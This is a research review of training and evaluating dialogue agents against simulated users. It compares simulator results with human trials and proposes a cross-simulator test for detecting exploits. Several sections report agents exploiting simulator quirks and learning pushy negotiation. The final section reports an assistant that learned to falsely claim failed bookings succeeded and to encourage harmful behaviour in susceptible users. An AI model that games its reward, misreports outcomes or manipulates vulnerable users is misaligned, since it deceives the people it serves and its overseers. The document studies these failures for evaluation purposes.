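Ranking agents is easier than measuring how well one performs, because only the order has to be right. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same assistants do best with simulated users as with people. They paid 107 people to hold 909 conversations with nine assistants, about either a math problem or a document they were writing, and to rate each assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the user, and a second copy rated the assistant.

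With a plain prompt, the rank correlation with human ratings (Spearman's ρ, maximum 1) was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulator also had a profile of the person it was imitating. Dou and colleagues drew each profile from that person's own conversation, so the higher figures show how well a simulator can reproduce known users and may not hold for new ones.

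These correlations are between averages, 27 per task, one for each assistant at each difficulty level or for each type of document. Single conversations are much noisier. When two people worked on the same math problem with the same assistant, their ratings differed by more than a point 56% of the time. If the averages are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.77 means that two averages picked at random will be in the right order about 79% of the time. That is enough to separate a strong assistant from a weak one, but two versions of the same agent will often differ by less.

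Simulated success rates can correlate highly with real ones and still be too high or too low. Suppose three agents succeed with 50%, 60% and 70% of people, and with 64%, 74% and 84% of simulated customers. The simulated rates rank the agents correctly, but each is 14 points too high.

The simulator ranks the agents correctly in this example because its error is the same for every agent. Equal error can't be assumed after training against the simulator, because training reinforces whatever behavior the simulator overrates. Dou and colleagues tested released assistants, so their correlations don't extend to an agent trained on thousands of conversations with the simulator that ranks it.

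A developer can therefore use a simulator to rank agents that didn't train on it, provided the gaps between their scores are clearly larger than the shift caused by switching simulators, which was up to 9 points in Seshadri and colleagues' test. Zhou and colleagues recommend repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to check the ranking. Estimating an agent's success rate with people requires human conversations on the tasks in question. With 100 conversations, an estimate of a 60% rate will usually be within about ten points.

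### Which differences an agent could exploit

Acting on many of these differences wouldn't raise an agent's reward. The table's figures and observations are measured, but its last column is inference.

| Simulated customer | People | What an agent could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| 59% of GPT-5-mini's messages contain a long dash | 1.7% | Nothing useful |
| GPT-5-mini puts 43% of its words into the first two messages | 32% | To act without asking questions |
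| GPT-4o suggests a change of plan in 19.1% of messages | 8.4% | That errors cost little, if the customer works around them |
| A prompted shopper stays patient with a bad recommender | Frustration rises | To persist or stall |
| GPT-5.1 rates the agent 1.11 points more human-like than people do | – | To sound pleasant, if ratings are the reward |

One can check the second row, for example, by making the simulated customer withhold information until the agent asks for it, then rerunning the tasks. If the agent's score drops, the customer's openness had been raising it, and training could have reinforced a habit of not asking.

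These comparisons all used finished models, and none trained an agent on the simulators it examined. They therefore show where an exploit could succeed but provide no evidence that any agent has learned one. Meshi and Goldman say that how realistic a simulator must be to train a good agent is still an open question, and answering it requires training assistants on different simulators and then testing them on people.

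The human data is also flawed, because most of the participants weren't real customers. They were paid to finish a conversation about somebody else's order, so they had no money at stake and little reason to leave. Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to discard conversations in which a participant hadn't made a reasonable effort, although many real customers don't make one. The studies may therefore understate how impatient customers are. Chen's matchmaking customers could leave whenever they liked, and they often stopped answering.

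Role-play may make people look worse than they are. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people, compared with 40.0% of those with simulated customers. Some participants had probably misread the instructions, but a real customer knows what she bought without needing a task description.

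## What earlier dialogue systems showed when they left the simulator

Researchers trained dialogue systems on simulated users long before language models could play either the user or the system, and some then tested the systems on people. These systems booked flights, found restaurants or sold movie tickets. At each turn, the policy picked from a fixed list of actions, such as asking for a destination or confirming a date, and other software put the choice into words.

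### Two kinds of simulated user

For years the usual choice was the agenda-based simulator, which Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues (2007) proposed in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*. It gives the simulated user a goal and a stack of remaining actions. If the goal is to find a cheap Spanish restaurant in the north and get its phone number, the stack holds "say Spanish", "say north", "say cheap" and "ask for the phone number". The simulator takes actions off the top as it performs them, and rules add new ones when the conversation requires it, for example when no restaurant matches and the user must change the goal.

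The goal also makes it possible to check the result. In Li and colleagues' movie-ticket simulator, a conversation succeeded only if the system answered every question and booked the right tickets, so the system gained nothing by falsely claiming success. But if no suitable ticket existed and the system correctly reported this, the conversation still counted as a failure, so training didn't reward the correct answer.

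A policy can also exploit how predictable a simulated user is. In *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues (2018) used an agenda-based simulator that always states its new preference after its goal changes. A policy trained on it can say "There is no Eritrean restaurant in the south" and wait, without learning to ask what else the user might like. A real user might just answer "Oh" and wait for a suggestion.

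Data-driven simulators learn the user's behavior from recorded conversations. The simplest, the bigram model, counts how often each user action aᵤ followed each system action aₛ and uses the frequencies as the probabilities P(aᵤ | aₛ). It ignores everything before the system's last action. Later versions use neural networks that read the whole conversation and write the reply in words. Developers turned to data partly because writing rules is slow and, for complicated tasks such as negotiation, impractical. Some simulators combine the two approaches. Keizer, Gasic and colleagues kept the agenda but estimated some of the user's decisions from real data in *Parameter estimation for agenda-based user simulation*.

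A policy can also exploit the bigram model's short memory. When the system says only "Flying to London", an implicit confirmation that repeats what it has understood without asking anything, callers often have nothing to say. But the recordings contain replies to turns that included such a confirmation, and the model doesn't separate the confirmation's effect from that of the rest of the turn. It therefore replies to the confirmation alone too, and a policy can fill in a whole booking this way.

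### Moving a policy to another simulator

Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues showed in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005) that policies do learn to exploit the simulator. They built three user models, the bigram, Levin and Pietquin models, from 697 recorded calls in which 97 people booked travel. The Levin model adds some conventional structure to the bigram model, so that a request for a city tends to get a city. The Pietquin model also has a simple goal, a memory and a level of satisfaction.

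The policy had to obtain and confirm four facts: origin, destination, date and time. Each fact could be unknown, known or confirmed, which makes 3⁴ = 81 states. In each turn, the system could request, implicitly confirm, explicitly confirm or leave out each fact. That gives 4⁴ − 1 = 255 combinations, and hanging up was the 256th action. The reward was +20 for completing the booking and −1 for every action, so training favored short calls.

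Each test call earned up to 50 points per fact and lost one point per action. The policy trained on the bigram model averaged 129.9 points in 100 simulated calls with that model, while the best of four hand-written systems had averaged 108.2 in the recorded calls. The policy's average fell to 62.9 when the Pietquin model simulated the user. In many states the policy only confirmed implicitly, and the Pietquin model seldom responds to implicit confirmations, so turns passed without progress.

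Changing simulators exposed this habit, but it did not expose the policies' habit of asking for many facts at once. All three policies opened by asking for the origin, destination, date and time together. They requested more than 90% of the unknown facts in each state, compared with 24% to 43% for the hand-written systems. Real callers would probably answer some of the questions, misunderstand others or hang up. None of the three simulators behaved like that, so testing each policy on the other two could not reveal the problem. A cross-simulator test, which runs an agent on a simulator it was not trained against, cannot find flaws that the simulators share.

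Schatzmann and colleagues also tried to judge the policies from recorded calls. For each of 643 calls, they measured how closely the system's actions agreed with a learned policy, then checked whether calls with closer agreement scored higher. The correlation was 0.28 for the Pietquin-trained policy, 0.21 for the Levin-trained one and 0.16 for the bigram-trained one. They suggest that this method can show whether a policy is merely exploiting its simulator. But even a correlation of 0.28 accounts for only 8% of the variation in scores, and the recorded systems asked for far fewer facts at a time, so the recordings are weak evidence of what happens when a system asks for all four at once.

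### Six simulators, then people

A larger comparison, *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (Shi, Qian and colleagues, 2019), also tested systems with people. The researchers built six simulated restaurant customers and trained one system on each. Three simulators followed an agenda and three learned their behavior from data. Within each group, the wording came from templates, real customers' sentences or a neural network. Every system had 200 conversations with every simulator. Then 100 paid online workers tested each system and said whether it had solved their problem. An answer of "partially" counted as half a success.

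In the table, the averages over the other five simulators are calculated from the grid of results that Shi and colleagues published.

| Simulator used in training | Success with that simulator | Average success with the other five | Solved, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, template wording | 98.3% | 78.9% | 81.4% |
| Agenda, real customers' wording | 92.5% | 94.3% | 90.6% |
| Agenda, generated wording | 98.0% | 86.8% | 90.4% |
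| Learned, template wording | 97.8% | 54.1% | 78.1% |
| Learned, real customers' wording | 96.5% | 50.0% | 82.3% |
| Learned, fully neural | 79.8% | 39.9% | 60.7% |

A system's success with its own simulator barely predicted its rank with human users. The rank correlation was 0.14, compared with 0.83 for average success with the other five simulators. Six systems are too few to trust the exact figures, and the human scores have margins of error of five to seven points. Still, the system with the second-lowest score on its own simulator tied with one other for the best score with people.

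The other simulators were much less reliable predictors of a system's success rate. Systems trained on learned simulators succeeded in only 20% to 36% of conversations with the agenda-based simulators, but people gave these systems scores of 61% to 82%.

These drops aren't evidence of exploits. The system trained on template wording fell from 97.5% to 54.0% when the simulator used real customers' sentences because the language was unfamiliar, although the rules behind the customer's choices were the same. Shi and colleagues attributed the weakness of the systems trained on learned simulators to a lack of practice with one question. Those simulators rarely asked whether there was "anything else", meaning another restaurant, but real users did ask.

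### Scores that rose and scores that fell

Kreyssig and colleagues compared an agenda-based simulator with a neural one trained on 1,609 restaurant conversations. They trained five policies on each simulator, for 4,000 conversations per policy, and tested each policy in 1,000 more.

The agenda-trained policies averaged 99.5% success with the agenda-based simulator and 45.5% with the neural one. The neural-trained policies averaged 96.6% with the neural simulator and 94.0% with the agenda-based one. These policies evidently transferred better, but they also showed a sign of exploitation. After only 1,000 training conversations, they had averaged 95.4% with the neural simulator and 97.3% with the agenda-based one. Further training raised their average with the neural simulator but lowered the scores of all five policies with the agenda-based one. Kreyssig and colleagues suggest that the policies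 were learning to exploit shortcomings of the neural simulator, but do not identify the behavior responsible.

They then tested four policies in 250 conversations each with paid online workers. The two policies trained with the neural simulator succeeded 91.8% and 93.4% of the time, and the two trained with the agenda-based simulator succeeded 90.0% and 88.5% of the time. The policy that reached 90.0% with the workers had reached only 71.5% with the neural simulator. Part of the reason for this gap is that the workers only had goals that the system could meet, while simulated users sometimes had to change theirs. The workers also judged success themselves, whereas in simulation a program checked the restaurant against the goal.

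Each rate has a margin of error of three to four points, so the neural simulator's advantage with people could be due to chance. The policy that scored 93.4% had trained for only 1,000 conversations, but its 1.6-point lead over the other neural-trained policy is too small to support the idea that policies learn bad habits later in training.

In *Budgeted Policy Learning for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019) used different methods to train four movie-ticket agents on the simulator of Li and colleagues, allowing each agent the equivalent of 300 user interactions. All four succeeded less often with people than in simulation, but their ranking stayed the same, and the best agent's success rate fell the least. The differences between the agents were statistically significant.

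Four agents would keep their order by luck one time in 24. The result doesn't contradict Shi and colleagues' findings, because their home scores came from six simulated customers, some much easier than others. Zhang and colleagues scored all four agents on one simulator, so an error common to all four wouldn't change their ranking.

Some of the fall was probably due to users' impatience. Real users could end a conversation that was going badly or taking too long, and this counted as a failure, while a simulated conversation could run to 40 turns. In one frustrating exchange from a related experiment, a user asked which theater was available, and the agent asked for the date, then the theater, then the city, and so on until it ran out of turns. That agent had trained with real users as well as a learned model of them, so simulation alone doesn't explain its behavior.

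### Policies that worked with people

Training in simulation could also produce systems that people liked. *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications* (Rieser and Lemon, 2011) describes an in-car music player that had to decide when to stop asking questions and whether to read out the matching songs or list them on a screen. To get data before any system existed, the researchers had six people secretly act as the system for 21 users. From those sessions they built a simulated user and trained a policy in about 20,000 simulated conversations.

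Seventeen people held 204 typed conversations, half with the trained policy and half with a baseline that imitated the average human operator. The trained policy's average reward was 44.1 in simulation and 37.6 with people, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But with about 100 conversations and a standard deviation of 61, the test could have missed a drop of 15 points. The baseline's average reward with people was −628. Participants rated the trained policy about 10% higher overall and found it easier to use.

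The baseline was weak because it did not limit the length of a list, and in simulation it once displayed 283 songs. Two features of the training probably helped the policy transfer. Rieser and Lemon derived the reward from users' questionnaires, which favored lists of about 15 songs, so the policy was learning something users had said they wanted. They also simulated misunderstandings in 30% of the user's turns, which made training harder than the test, which used typed input.

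Janarthanam and Lemon's *Adaptive Referring Expression Generation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* compared hand-written adaptive rules with a policy learned by reinforcement learning for choosing between technical and everyday terms. With real users, the learned policy adapted to their vocabulary 20.8% more accurately on average than the rules did. In Schatzmann and colleagues' 2007 paper, people completed more than 90% of their tasks with the policy trained on the original agenda-based simulator. These results show that a policy can learn useful behavior from a crude simulated user, but they don't rule out that it learned an exploit as well.

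### What carries over to language models

None of these experiments counted the same exploit both in simulation and with people. Schatzmann and colleagues identified two exploits in 2005 but didn't test with people. Later studies did, but they reported mainly success, ratings and dialogue length. Rieser and Lemon came closest because they compared the policy's behavior as well as its scores. Their policy displayed an average of 11.2 songs on the screen in simulation and 8.7 with people, and the same comparison would work for an exploit.

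A frozen policy would open every real call by asking four questions at once, because the system is designed to start each call with all four facts unknown. Only a trial with real callers could show how much harm this does, or whether a system that kept learning from them would stop doing it.

The cross-simulator test doesn't depend on the size of the action set, and it also exposed the problem in Zeng and colleagues' language-model agent. The test may miss more now, since language models playing customers tend to be similarly polite and patient. A low score on a new simulator is a reason to read the transcripts, but the restaurant experiments show that such a score can be a poor estimate of success with people.

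Other results depend on the older technology. Much of the loss in Shi and colleagues' experiment came from unfamiliar wording, which language models handle far better. The older policies were also easier to inspect. Rieser and Lemon's policy fits in a table of 371 states and actions, so a developer can look up its action in each state before anyone uses it. A language-model agent's policy can't be listed this way, so a developer has to sample conversations to learn how it behaves.

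A small action set also limits what a policy can exploit. The restaurant systems of Shi and colleagues had six actions, all worded from templates, and simple rules blocked impossible steps such as making a reservation before suggesting a restaurant. Such a system can ask too many questions or leave one unanswered, but it can't flatter a customer, invent a discount or make up an excuse for a failed booking. The modest losses that some of these systems showed with people therefore don't limit how much a language-model agent might lose.

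## Testing language-model assistants on people after training on simulated users

Suh and colleagues ran an experiment on a question that the restaurant and movie-ticket studies could not settle for language models. They trained several copies of one assistant, each with a different simulated user, keeping the starting model, scoring and training method the same. Then 283 people compared the resulting assistants.

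### The simulated users

The assistant was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an openly available model with 3 billion parameters. All the simulators used a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family. After each simulated conversation of up to five exchanges, two other language models rated the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10, and their average rating was the reward. These judges were given a summary of what the user wanted, but the assistant was not. Training used GRPO, the kind of group comparison that Zeng and colleagues used. It ran five rollouts per task and took about 100,000 conversations per assistant.

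Three of the simulators were role-players, models given written instructions to act as a user. The plain role-player wrote every message itself. Another version opened with a real message from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT models, then wrote the rest itself. The most varied version also drew a personality for each conversation, such as an impatient user or a careless typist.

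Suh and colleagues built the remaining simulator by fine-tuning the same 14-billion-parameter model on the users' side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations. It learned to predict what a person would write next and when the person would leave, whereas the role-players almost never ended a conversation.

As a control, the researchers trained one more assistant without any simulated user. It wrote single replies to real WildChat conversations, and the same two judges rated them.

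### What people preferred

Each participant worked on a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with two anonymous assistants, whose responses appeared side by side. For at least five turns, the participant picked the better response, and the conversation continued from there. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants.

The assistant trained with the plain role-player won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained model (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so training brought no detectable benefit, although a small one is possible. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained model and 57.3% with the role-play-trained assistant, and both confidence intervals lie above 50%.

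Participants often found the role-play-trained assistant thorough and polished, but stiff and full of bullet points. They described the other trained assistant as more personal, though sometimes long-winded.

People tested only the assistant trained with the plain role-player, which scored lowest of the trained assistants on WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations with a checklist for each. Three judges that had no part in training checked the answers. The untrained model satisfied 51.1% of the checklist items, and the plain role-player's assistant satisfied 53.6%. Real opening messages raised this to 56.6%, and personalities to 57.7%. The fine-tuned simulator's assistant reached 61.5%. A better role-player might therefore have produced an assistant that people preferred to the untrained model.

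Using a larger model as the role-player didn't clearly help. With a 32-billion-parameter model playing the user, the assistant reached 59.2%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the result of the assistant trained with it from 60.7% to 64.8%.

### How the gains transferred

Suh and colleagues also ran a cross-simulator test on about 18,000 held-out tasks. They added a simulator, fine-tuned on a separate set of WildChat conversations, that no assistant had trained with. The judges used in training also scored this test, with scores rescaled to 100. The table gives the untrained model's score with each simulator and the points each trained assistant gained over it, calculated from the published scores.

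| Simulator in the test | Untrained score | Trained with plain role-player | Trained with personalities | Trained with fine-tuned simulator | Trained without a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-player | 68.5 | +20.0 | +19.1 | +20.2 | +19.3 |
| Role-player, real opening | 63.3 | +19.6 | +23.0 | +24.2 | +22.0 |
| Role-player, personalities | 63.1 | +16.7 | +20.7 | +21.7 | +20.2 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | +12.0 | +19.4 | +21.6 | +20.0 |
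| Fine-tuned, separate data | 61.1 | +11.9 | +15.7 | +21.7 | +19.8 |

Training with the plain role-player raised the assistant's score by 20 points with that simulator (from 68.5 to 88.5) but by only 12 points with the fine-tuned simulator (from 60.9 to 72.9), so two fifths of the gain did not transfer.

Suh and colleagues warn against comparing raw scores between rows, because judges give higher ratings when the user is cooperative. The shortfall in gains reflects something about the role-play-trained assistant, rather than the judges' scores varying less with the fine-tuned simulator. Less variation should have reduced every assistant's gain, but the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator gained slightly more with that simulator than with the plain role-player.

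Much less of it showed up with the other role-players, with whom the same assistant still gained 19.6 and 16.7 points. A developer who tested only with role-players could therefore have concluded that most of the improvement was real.

### Running the test before recruiting people

A developer needs two versions of the agent, one from just before simulator training and one from just after. The developer also needs two simulators, the one used for training (A) and another (B).

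1. Choose a B that is unlikely to share A's flaws. If A is a prompted model, a model fine-tuned on real users' messages is a good choice, and a second prompt for the same model is a poor one.
2. Run both versions of the agent with both simulators on the same held-out tasks.
3. Score all the conversations with a judge that played no part in training, or by checking the real outcome where possible.
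4. Divide the gain with B by the gain with A.
5. Read the conversations in which the trained agent did well with A and badly with B, and count any suspicious behavior in all four sets.

In symbols, the share of the gain that transfers is

(B after − B before) / (A after − A before).

The ratio is 12.0 / 20.0, or 0.60, for the assistant trained with the plain role-player and tested with the fine-tuned simulator. It is 21.7 / 21.6, or about 1, for the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator and tested with the version built from separate data. If possible, one should also run an agent trained without A, because its results show whether high scores are attainable with B at all.

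The test can use fewer than 18,000 tasks. Judging from the published confidence intervals, 500 conversations in each of the four sets would measure the difference between the two gains to within four or five points. That is precise enough to detect the eight-point difference here, but detecting a much smaller one would require more conversations.

The test's ranking of the trained assistants agreed with people's preferences, and Suh and colleagues suggest the test as a practical substitute for a human study. However, people compared only three assistants, including the untrained one, so there is little evidence about how well the test would predict people's preferences among other assistants.

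The size of the improvement carried over less well. The role-play-trained assistant gained 12 points with the fine-tuned simulator, but people had no detectable preference for it over the untrained model. The training judges may have rewarded qualities that people don't value. The tasks also differed, because the simulated conversations covered all kinds of requests while people worked only on writing.

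Suh and colleagues acknowledge that a fine-tuned simulator can also become unreliable when training leads the agent into conversations unlike those the simulator learned from. They had to resample replies when their simulator started repeating itself.

### Exploits, narrow practice or overfitting to the judges

The assistant trained on role-play may have lost part of its gain because it had learned to exploit quirks of its simulated user. It may also have been trained on too narrow a range of conversations, or learned to score well with the judges rather than help the user.

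All the assistants trained with the same two judges, so the judges alone can't explain the differences between the assistants. For example, the control assistant never practised with a simulated user, yet it satisfied 61.0% of the WildBench checklist items, far more than the assistant trained with the plain role-player and about as many as the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator.

The choice of judge can still matter a lot. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant satisfied 28.8% of the WildBench items before training. Training with a prompted simulator raised this to 32.5% when a small judge provided the reward and to 39.8% when a larger judge did. With the larger judge, replacing the prompted simulator with a fine-tuned one raised the result only to 40.6%.

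The closest comparison by Suh and colleagues also used a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant and real opening messages, but the fine-tuned simulator's advantage was 5.1 points instead of 0.8. The experiments differed in simulator size and conversation length, among other things, so the benefit of a fine-tuned simulator evidently depends on the setup.

The scores show little sign of a large exploit. The role-play-trained assistant scored 88.5 with its own simulator, compared with 87.8 for the control, which was trained without a simulator, and 88.7 for the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator. An exploit worth many points should have put the role-play-trained assistant well ahead, unless all three were close to the highest score the judges would give. That assistant could still have reached the same score through behavior that worked less well elsewhere.

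The results fit better with the assistant having practiced on too narrow a range of conversations. When Suh and colleagues gave the role-player real opening messages, the assistant's gain with the fine-tuned simulator rose from 12.0 to 17.3 points. Adding personalities raised it to 19.4. In conversations with the fine-tuned simulator, the assistant trained with real openings fell further behind the one trained on that simulator as the conversations got longer. With the role-player it trained on, the gap stayed roughly constant. Suh and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to this mismatch between training and deployment.

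But a more varied simulated user is also harder to exploit, so the same improvement would occur if the assistant had been relying on a quirk of the earlier one. The experiment separates the effect of the simulated user from that of the judges, but not exploitation from narrow practice. Distinguishing those two would require counting specific behaviors. An exploit should show up as an action that becomes more frequent during training, and narrow practice as situations the assistant handles badly, such as an unclear follow-up question.

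### Why CollabLLM's assistant did better with people

An earlier experiment with a role-playing simulator had a more encouraging result. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to work with users on documents, code and math problems, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user.

Their reward looks ahead. For a given response, the simulator continues the conversation for a limited number of turns, and the response earns the average value of the resulting conversations. That value is approximately

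task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity.

The task score compares the final answer with a reference. For documents, it measures the overlap in wording with a real article. λ sets the penalty for each token, or piece of text, that the user has to read or write. A language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1.

In the human study, 201 online workers each wrote a document over at least eight turns with the trained assistant, the untrained model, or the untrained model instructed to ask questions. Among users of the trained assistant, 56.9% rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39.3% of users of the untrained model. They also finished 10.4% sooner. Users of the model instructed to ask questions took the longest, and one complained that it asked the same things "over and over".

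The abstract reports a 17.6% increase in satisfaction, which appears to be the percentage-point difference between 56.9% and 39.3%. The published percentages fit groups of 58 and 61 people. With groups that small, the margin of error on the difference is about 18 points, so the 17.6-point improvement in document ratings could be due to chance. The evidence on engagement is somewhat stronger, since 63.8% found the trained assistant highly engaging, compared with 42.6% for the untrained one.

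Suh and colleagues took their role-playing instructions and their judges' rubric from *CollabLLM*, so the instructions alone can't explain why their assistant failed to improve. The reward is a more likely reason. Suh and colleagues rewarded their assistant only for how helpful the judges found it. In *CollabLLM*, part of the reward depended on a reference answer, so the simulated user couldn't influence that part by being agreeable, and wordy conversations lowered the reward.

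Other differences between the studies could matter as much. Wu and colleagues used a larger assistant and a different model to simulate the user, and they included document writing in training. Their participants also had a whole conversation with one assistant before giving a final rating. In the side-by-side study, participants compared a clarifying question with a finished draft at every turn, which could hide the benefit of asking first. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

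Wu and colleagues' result shows that training an assistant with a role-playing simulator can probably still make it more useful to people. They didn't try a fine-tuned simulator either, so their result doesn't show that a role-playing one is as good.

The trained habit of asking for clarification also carried over to an unfamiliar task, answering questions about short dialogues. After training on coding conversations, the assistant asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% before training, but also on 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6%. This test used a fixed dataset, so it doesn't show how people would react.

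*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) compared an assistant trained in simulation with an untrained one in 456 rounds with 76 participants. The trained assistant brought the results closer to reference descriptions and images. Participants answered an average of 2.81 questions with the trained assistant and 4.90 with the untrained one. In simulation, by contrast, when the assistants could ask freely, the untrained model rarely asked questions and training made it ask more.

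A developer who had measured only the simulated conversations would have predicted the wrong direction. The results with people may have differed partly because the human participants began with detailed requests (a median of 74 words).

### What the human trials leave open

The assistants that people tested were small by current standards. A larger model might cope better with unfamiliar users, or it might find exploits that a small one does not. *MIMESIS* (2026) uses a similar design to compare GPT-5.5 with a learned simulator as the training user, but its 8-billion-parameter agent is also far smaller than leading commercial models.

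Suh and colleagues also appear to have trained each assistant only once, so their confidence intervals cover variation between participants but not between training runs. Repeating the training with the 1.5-billion-parameter model produced the same ranking of assistants on WildBench, which makes it less likely that a lucky run explains the results.

Writing help offers few opportunities for the habits that matter most in customer service, because there are no refunds to misreport or customers to pressure. The side-by-side design also makes exploits that take several turns harder to see, because the participant keeps choosing which assistant's response becomes part of the conversation. For example, if an assistant presses only after two refusals, the conversation may never reach that point.

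*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a design better suited to service agents. The researchers trained one agent with persona-based simulated users and another with the basic simulator, then had 36 people hold 239 chats with them about retail and airline tasks. Participants received instructions and facts as the conversation unfolded, so they didn't have to follow a rigid script. Neither they nor the researchers knew which agent was which. With about 120 chats per agent, such a trial can detect differences in success rate of roughly 13 points or more but would miss many smaller ones.

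A preference for one assistant over another also doesn't show whether a particular habit persisted. An assistant could win 58% of comparisons while making more false claims than before. Researchers would have to count how often the habit occurs before and after training, both with the simulator and with people. Suh and colleagues have released their trained assistants, simulators and simulated conversations, so others could make the simulator counts without training anything.

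## Pushy and manipulative tactics learned from simulated people

Comparing how often an agent pressures customers in simulation and in deployment requires readers of the same transcript to agree on what counts as pressure. "Pushy" is too vague for that, but it covers several acts that are easy to count.

### A coding scheme

| Code | Count it when the agent | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| R, repeated demand | makes the same request again after a refusal, with no new terms or facts | Agent turns that follow a refusal |
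| U, false urgency | mentions a deadline or shortage that the company's records don't support | All claims about deadlines or shortages |
| W, withheld option | hides an available option when the user asks about it | Questions about options that exist |
| C, needless confirmation | asks the user to confirm something again, although nothing has changed and no rule requires it | All requests for confirmation |

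Unnecessary requests for confirmation aren't always pressure, but they can wear down a customer who wants to cancel. For U and W, the coder needs the company's records and rules as well as the transcript.

Suppose a customer asks a gym's agent to cancel her membership. The agent offers her three months at half price, and she declines. It repeats the offer (R), and she declines again. It then makes the offer a third time and says it ends tonight, although the gym has set no end date (R and U). She declines again and asks whether she could pause her membership instead. The gym allows free pauses, but the agent answers that it can only cancel (W). She tells it to go ahead. The agent asks whether she is sure, as the gym's rules require, and she says yes. It asks once more (C), she says yes again, and it cancels the membership.

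The agent took seven turns, four of which received at least one code. It repeated its demand after two of three refusals. Its only claim of urgency was false, it withheld the only option the customer asked about, and one of its two requests for confirmation was unnecessary. A single pushiness score would hide these differences. Because simulated and real customers refuse at different rates, comparisons between them should use the number of repeated demands per refusal.

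*IB-RL* (2026), a paper on training dialogue agents for tasks such as telephone sales, links similar codes to changes in three numbers, w, t and p, which apparently stand for the customer's willingness, trust and patience. Manufactured urgency lowers t by 0.15 and doesn't change the other two. Pitching at length to someone who has said they are busy lowers p by 0.10. Repeating the same push for three or more turns without new information lowers w by 0.04 and p by 0.05. Such rules let a developer make pressure counterproductive in simulation, but the agent will learn the right behavior only if real customers react in roughly the same way.

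### Negotiators that repeated their demands

The clearest evidence that a pushy habit learned in simulation can persist with people comes from *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), which trained small neural networks to bargain in English over books, hats and balls. The full set was worth 10 points to each side, but the two sides valued the individual items differently and couldn't see each other's values. If they didn't agree on a split, both got nothing.

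The researchers first trained networks to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, but these networks compromised too readily. They then trained one network further by reinforcement learning, in 4,086 conversations with a frozen copy of the imitator that served as the simulated partner. The researchers also tried planning, in which the agent simulates several ways the conversation could continue before choosing each message. They tested agents with and without reinforcement learning, and with and without planning, against both the simulated partner and paid online workers, who believed they were bargaining with another person.

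| Agent | Score with simulated partner | Deals with simulated partner | Score with people | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Imitation, with planning | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, with planning | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the agents' average score with the simulated partner by 1.7 points without planning and 1.0 with it, but lowered their score with people by 0.4 and 0.6 points, respectively. The paper says the agents trained by reinforcement learning did better with people than those trained by imitation. Without planning, this is true only of negotiations that ended in a deal, where they averaged 6.4 points against 6.2. The results have no margins of error, so the small drops in score could be noise, but the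 fall in agreement is larger and appears both with and without planning.

Lewis and colleagues trace the failed deals to aggressive bargaining. Their reward-seeking agents tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked better on the simulated partner than on people. Many people took zero points rather than give in. If the workers' pay resembled that in the data collection, 15 cents per conversation and 5 more for a top score, walking away cost them very little. People with more at stake, such as house buyers, might put up with more pressure.

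The agents also often opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counteroffer, which people found frustrating. In the recorded negotiations, messages that opened this way usually came at the end, and partners rarely kept bargaining after them. The researchers suggest that the agents learned from this to expect their partners to accept.

Both habits fit the definition of a simulator exploit, and both continued with real people. But the evidence that training caused them is indirect, because the researchers describe them from transcripts and don't report how often either occurred before and after training.

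### Assistants that single out susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what an assistant learns when its reward is the user's approval. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training, in four settings: therapy-like chats, bookings, advice about risky actions, and political questions. Language models played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10, with no real people involved. In each round, the researchers trained the assistant to imitate the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and avoid the worst-rated sixteenth.

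In the booking setting, the tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give low ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. The assistant learned to claim the booking had succeeded, cast doubt on the trip, or ask for more information as though it had never tried to book. Asking for more information can look diligent, so a coder needs the tool log to recognize it as stalling.

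In the therapy setting, the researchers varied the share of "gameable" users, who rewarded the assistant for encouraging harmful behavior such as drug use. Each user came with notes, and the notes on gameable users implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while treating the others properly.

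The assistant could learn to identify gameable users even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In a version where gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, it learned to go by the color. In another version, nothing at the start of the conversation distinguished the two groups, so the assistant had to tell them apart from their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

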